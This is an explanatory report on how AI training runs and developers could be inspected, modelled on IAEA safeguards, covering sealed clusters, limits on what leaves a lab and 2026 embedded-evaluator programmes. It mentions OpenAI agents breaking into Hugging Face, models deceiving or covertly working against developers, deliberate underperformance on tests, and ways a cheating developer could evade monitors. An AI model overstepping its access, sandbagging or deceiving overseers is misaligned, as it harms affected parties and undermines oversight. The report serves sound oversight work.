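None of these would find a data centre that the state hasn't declared. That would take intelligence agencies, whistleblowers and inspectors who track chips from the factory, much as the IAEA relies on more than its laboratories to look for undeclared nuclear sites.

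### How ready the pieces are

Scher and Thiergart rate each measure's feasibility and estimate its development time. Baker and colleagues give no ratings but list the research problems that still need solving.

| At Rokkasho | For an AI model | Scher and Thiergart's rating in 2024 | Open problem according to Baker and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's declaration | Full record of the training run | High, under 1 year | Storing sensitive data safely |
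| Evidence that the vial came from the right tank | Memory snapshots from individual chips | Medium, 1–5 years | Identifying models and data that a developer has disguised |
| The OSL | Sealed cluster | Medium, 1–6 years | Building small clusters that both sides can secure |
| Measurement | Partial re-execution | Medium, 1–5 years | Detecting code and data designed to deceive |
| Material balance | Compute accounting | Medium, under 1 year | Better sensors, and estimates of how efficiently chips can work |

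The times depend on somebody doing the research. In early 2025, most of the problems on Baker and colleagues' list were receiving little or none, and the team expects that a cheat could get round the technical measures until that changes. In April 2026, Ansari sorted 20 hardware mechanisms on a scale from deployable to speculative and found that the ones a treaty would need most, including cryptographic proof of training, were the least mature. He also argues that the equipment only needs to reveal tampering, as the IAEA's seals do, rather than prevent it.

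Ansari cites an estimate that hardware built into every AI chip would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to come into wide enough use. Accounting precisely for the chips' time might require millions of sensors. A sealed cluster needs perhaps a few thousand chips in one room, which inspectors can guard, test and replace without touching the developer's own machines. This cluster is the part of the system that resembles the Rokkasho laboratory, and it is therefore probably the easiest part to build. It can check only what the developer declares, so its results are of little use unless inspectors can also find undeclared computation.

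## Who would run such a laboratory for AI, and what could leave it

A sealed cluster on the developer's premises would keep the files in the building, but the inspectors leave each day and must report their findings. The developer needs limits on what the inspectors take out, whether in notes or in memory, but those limits must leave them free to report a violation.

### Terabytes and kilobytes

A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, fills a terabyte. If nothing left the cluster except a report of 10 kilobytes a day, a thief who hid the model in the reports would need

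10¹² ÷ 10⁴ = 10⁸ days

or about 274,000 years. Even at a gigabyte a day the theft would take almost three years, and by then the model would probably be out of date. This assumes that the reports are the only way out. A one-terabyte drive fits in a pocket and takes 33 minutes to fill at 500 megabytes a second, so any disk that enters the room would have to stay there.

Training methods are far smaller. A developer may have spent millions of dollars on experiments to find a better one, yet the formula, the settings and a note on when to use them might fill only 4 kilobytes, or about 650 words. That would fit in a single daily report, and an analyst could memorise it.

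Fixed-format verdicts limit how much information can leave in the written report. Suppose the inspectors re-run 59 segments of a training run, and the cluster may report only "agrees", "disagrees" or "could not run" for each. The whole report then carries at most 59 × log₂ 3 ≈ 94 bits, or about 12 bytes. A dishonest inspector who controlled every entry would need about 340 reports to get the 4 kilobytes out. Most of the entries would also be false, and the developer could show this by running the segments again.

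If a segment fails, a short verdict like "disagrees" doesn't explain why, and it won't convince anyone who already doubts the inspectors. The inspectors could keep the details inside the facility and go through them there with the developer's staff. But some findings don't fit on a form. Evaluators who test whether a model deceives its developers end up with transcripts, and they have to write out their judgement of those transcripts in sentences.

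### Reviewing a report without controlling it

The developer and the inspectors both have good reason to read a longer report before it leaves the laboratory. The developer checks it for secrets, and the inspectors check that nobody has altered their conclusions. The developer could use secrecy as an excuse to remove unfavourable findings.

AI companies have already had to negotiate with outside evaluators over what the evaluators may disclose. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report from October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish. A person familiar with earlier dealings told Reuters that information the companies regard as crucial intellectual property can also matter for judging a model's risks, which leads to disputes.

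Anthropic later accepted that it can't veto the findings of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. It can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, and METR can publicly question those redactions without revealing what was removed.

OpenAI's terms are tighter. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, from Transluce, another nonprofit evaluator, explains that OpenAI may request redactions of non-public information, and that Transluce may tell the public if these meaningfully affected its conclusions. However, Transluce can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The unredacted findings go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If an inspectorate's task were to check that developers test powerful models before release, it couldn't work under a ban on publishing results about internal models, because every unreleased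 model is an internal one.

Conversations with employees need rules too. thezvi's newsletter article *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes the terms for Apollo Research, a third evaluator. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) recommends that evaluators keep editorial control and state whether any redaction materially affects their conclusions. That doesn't settle when they can publish. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants time to fix the problems assessors find before the findings are published. This is sensible for a security hole that someone could exploit, but a delay without a deadline would let the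 company block publication indefinitely.

An inspectorate could avoid most of these disputes by fixing its verdict before the developer reads anything. The inspectors would sign a short verdict and give every party its hash, so that any later change could be detected. The developer would then have a deadline for reviewing the longer text, and anything it removed would leave a visible gap. Rokkasho has a similar rule for the operator, which must make its declaration before it sees the inspectors' result.

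### What people remember

Nobody can make analysts forget what they have learned, so the developer can only limit what they see, choose them carefully, and restrict where they work next. Charnock and colleagues list several measures, including supervision, physical separation from unrelated work, limits on what evaluators take off the site, vetting, and contractual cooling-off periods.

Anthropic withholds the architecture of its models, a secret that fits in a few kilobytes. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that the company fears leaks because the evaluators may also work for other companies, but that it generally tries to share such details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. METR's team is also kept separate from METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects.

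*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) suggests showing certain information only to some of the auditors, on site and under a restrictive confidentiality agreement. It also suggests that an AI system could summarise material too sensitive to share directly, though the auditors would then have to trust the summary. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), evaluators who investigated OpenAI in the summer of 2026 had so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as having "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers".

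Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods in both directions, so that someone who has just left a developer doesn't audit it and an auditor doesn't move straight to a job in the industry. The second rule protects secrets and gives auditors less reason to please a future employer. But the people who can read training code are the people AI companies most want to hire, and few of them will accept a long ban without pay. Developers already run much the same risk of losing secrets through their own staff, who know more than any visitor and also change jobs.

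Vetting gives the host some say over who inspects it. OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team and can screen for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Those are fair grounds, but a host could use them to turn away the most capable people. It would help if the host had to give reasons and could refuse only a set number of candidates.

### Three ways to staff the laboratory

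The table compares the arrangement at Rokkasho with two alternatives. Its last column covers an agreement between rival states, where the host government itself may cheat.

| Staff | What the arrangement protects | Whom others have to trust | If the host state is a rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host-state staff beside an international team | The host's secrets, and long experience with the equipment | The host state's analysts | They can guard the exit, but their results will convince nobody abroad |
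| International team alone | The verdict, against pressure from the host | Every inspector's discretion | The host will object to inspectors from the rival state |
| Private evaluators inside the company | The company's secrets, by contract | Evaluators whom the company chose | The rival has little reason to accept their findings |

The first model suits a case where the company is suspected of cheating. A government institute that tests AI models could supply the permanent staff, as NMCC does at Rokkasho. If the government were involved in the cheating, an international team would have to do every important step itself.

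*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes an International AI Agency, which is the closest thing to a plan for the second model. The agency would grow out of the existing network of government AI safety institutes, starting with evaluations and later moving on to trial inspections of data centres. Only countries whose regulation it had certified could import the most advanced chips, which would give governments a reason to let inspectors in. No such agency exists, and one that paid IAEA salaries would find it hard to compete with AI companies for specialists.

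Only private evaluators do this work so far. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not, because it is too small, isn't independent enough and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. He quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, though a bank can't send those supervisors away.

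All three models face the 4-kilobyte problem under an agreement between rivals. A cooling-off period is a contract, and a court in the analyst's home country is unlikely to enforce it for the other side's benefit. The only real protection is to let analysts from the rival state see as little as possible. Baker and colleagues rely on equipment that both sides have vetted and clusters that both sides can physically secure. A machine could then compare the weights without anyone reading them.

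Somebody still has to read the code, because a fake training program can produce the declared result. Both sides might accept analysts from a third country for this work, though each would worry that the other had recruited them. Baker and colleagues also count interviews with staff, whistleblower programmes and national intelligence as separate sources of evidence. None of these needs new technology, but interviews and whistleblower programmes depend on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are.

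### What exists at the end of 2026

On 12 September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators continuing, "employee-like" access to check whether the company follows its safety practices. Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, pledged the same. Later that month, both companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, dated 29 September. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the relevant pledge as a promise to work with independent external auditors or evaluators.

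Evaluators have since been working on the developers' premises, and two short assessments took place before the pledges.

| Host and date | Evaluators | Time on site | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March | One METR researcher | Three weeks | Part of the system that monitors Anthropic's own AI agents |
| OpenAI, July and August | METR and Redwood Research | Six days | How OpenAI's agents came to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models |
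| Anthropic, from October | Six METR staff | Continuing | Risks, incidents and safety practices |
| OpenAI, announced in November | Six staff of Apollo Research | Four months | Whether models covertly work against their developers |
| OpenAI, from early December | Transluce | Six weeks | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests |

The first assessment found several vulnerabilities that Anthropic hadn't known about. Charnock and colleagues report that during the second, the evaluators couldn't query the model involved or look directly at the infrastructure data.

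METR's six staff at Anthropic now have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as the company's own risk assessment teams. They do not have access to customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture. CNA describes METR as the only evaluator in the highest of three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in that tier and is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons part of Anthropic's August risk report.

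OpenAI has been more restrictive. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, names Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a firm that studies the inner workings of models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's promise of "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including model checkpoints, source code and training data. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. METR's first assessment covers only OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, so its work is closer to consultancy than to inspection.

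Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, as saying that no assessor can see the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for such assessments, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to more employees. thezvi adds that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which was the main purpose of Amodei's proposal. The criticism is fair if one judges the programme by Altman's pledge, although the evaluators have far more access than outsiders had a year earlier.

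None of this work closely resembles the OSL's. The evaluators mostly study how models behave and how companies supervise them, and they use the host's computers. METR can sample checkpoints from OpenAI's training run, but it would have no simple way to prove that they are the originals unless OpenAI had committed to the record beforehand. However, Apollo Research, an evaluator, has proposed something like the operator's declaration. Its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) would have developers make specific safety claims, which evaluators then try to verify or disprove.

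Legal powers are stronger than the pledges in one respect, because a company can't withdraw from them. Article 92 of the EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models itself or through independent experts. It can request access to a model through an interface or other technical means, including the source code, but this doesn't amount to a right to work in the developer's building. The EU's code of practice for such models also requires its signatories to bring in qualified independent evaluators, and Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the law. However, Ansari points out that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom have all relied on companies' own figures for the amount of computation used in training, with no independent technical means of checking them.

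### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit justifies. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At the higher levels, they assume less and examine the whole organisation.

- AAL-1 corresponds to the best practice of early 2026, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a baseline for all the most advanced AI.
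- AAL-2 involves more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a view of risks across the company. They recommend it as a near-term goal for the leading developers.
- AAL-3 goes further, and they don't consider it technically or organisationally feasible yet.
- AAL-4, which is also not yet feasible, would allow auditors to rule out materially significant deception by the company.

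METR's work at Anthropic probably comes closest to AAL-2, while OpenAI's narrower projects look more like a deeper version of AAL-1. A treaty between rivals would need something near AAL-4, because each side would have to assume that the other might deceive it. The sealed cluster is only one of the things AAL-4 would require.

Brundage and colleagues also warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing their models and the software around them. They want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to lapse when those conditions change. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment, with a detailed public report at least every quarter. For assessment this frequent, a permanent laboratory on the site makes more sense than a visiting team.

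### When the host can watch the inspectors

One drawback of working on site is that the host can see which files inspectors open, which tests they run and whom they meet, especially if they use its computers. A developer that learns the test questions could train its next model to do well on them, or to do badly on purpose.

In nuclear practice, inspectors can work while the operator watches if the operator has already declared its figures. JNFL knows which vessels the inspectors sample, so the IAEA has to protect only its own data and a few important secrets, such as which samples will get an additional analysis.

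Re-execution can be just as open, because the developer has already committed to its training record. The developer's staff could stand behind the inspectors and watch them re-run every segment.

Capability tests are harder to protect. Suppose inspectors have 1,000 questions and draw 100 at random on each visit. If the host sees the questions each time, it will have seen about 410 of them after five visits and 650 after ten. The inspectors would have to keep writing new ones, which is expensive when each question takes an expert in biological weapons to write.

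Allowing only a fixed-format verdict to leave the cluster would also give the developer less reason to examine the inspectors' questions, because software that stole the weights could not send them out. The developer could guard the door and check the verdict's length without looking at the inspectors' screens. The inspectors should not read the model's answers, since they might remember sensitive information after they leave, so the cluster would have to mark the answers automatically. Automatic marking is easy for multiple-choice questions but unreliable for long answers.

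Interviews have no comparable protection. Apollo's assessors at OpenAI may speak freely only with approved employees. If anyone else approaches them, they have to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio. An employee who knew that a record was false therefore couldn't tell the assessors without the employer's knowledge. METR proposed in October that developers allow private interviews. Baker and colleagues propose adding whistleblower programmes, which could let staff report a violation without approaching the laboratory.
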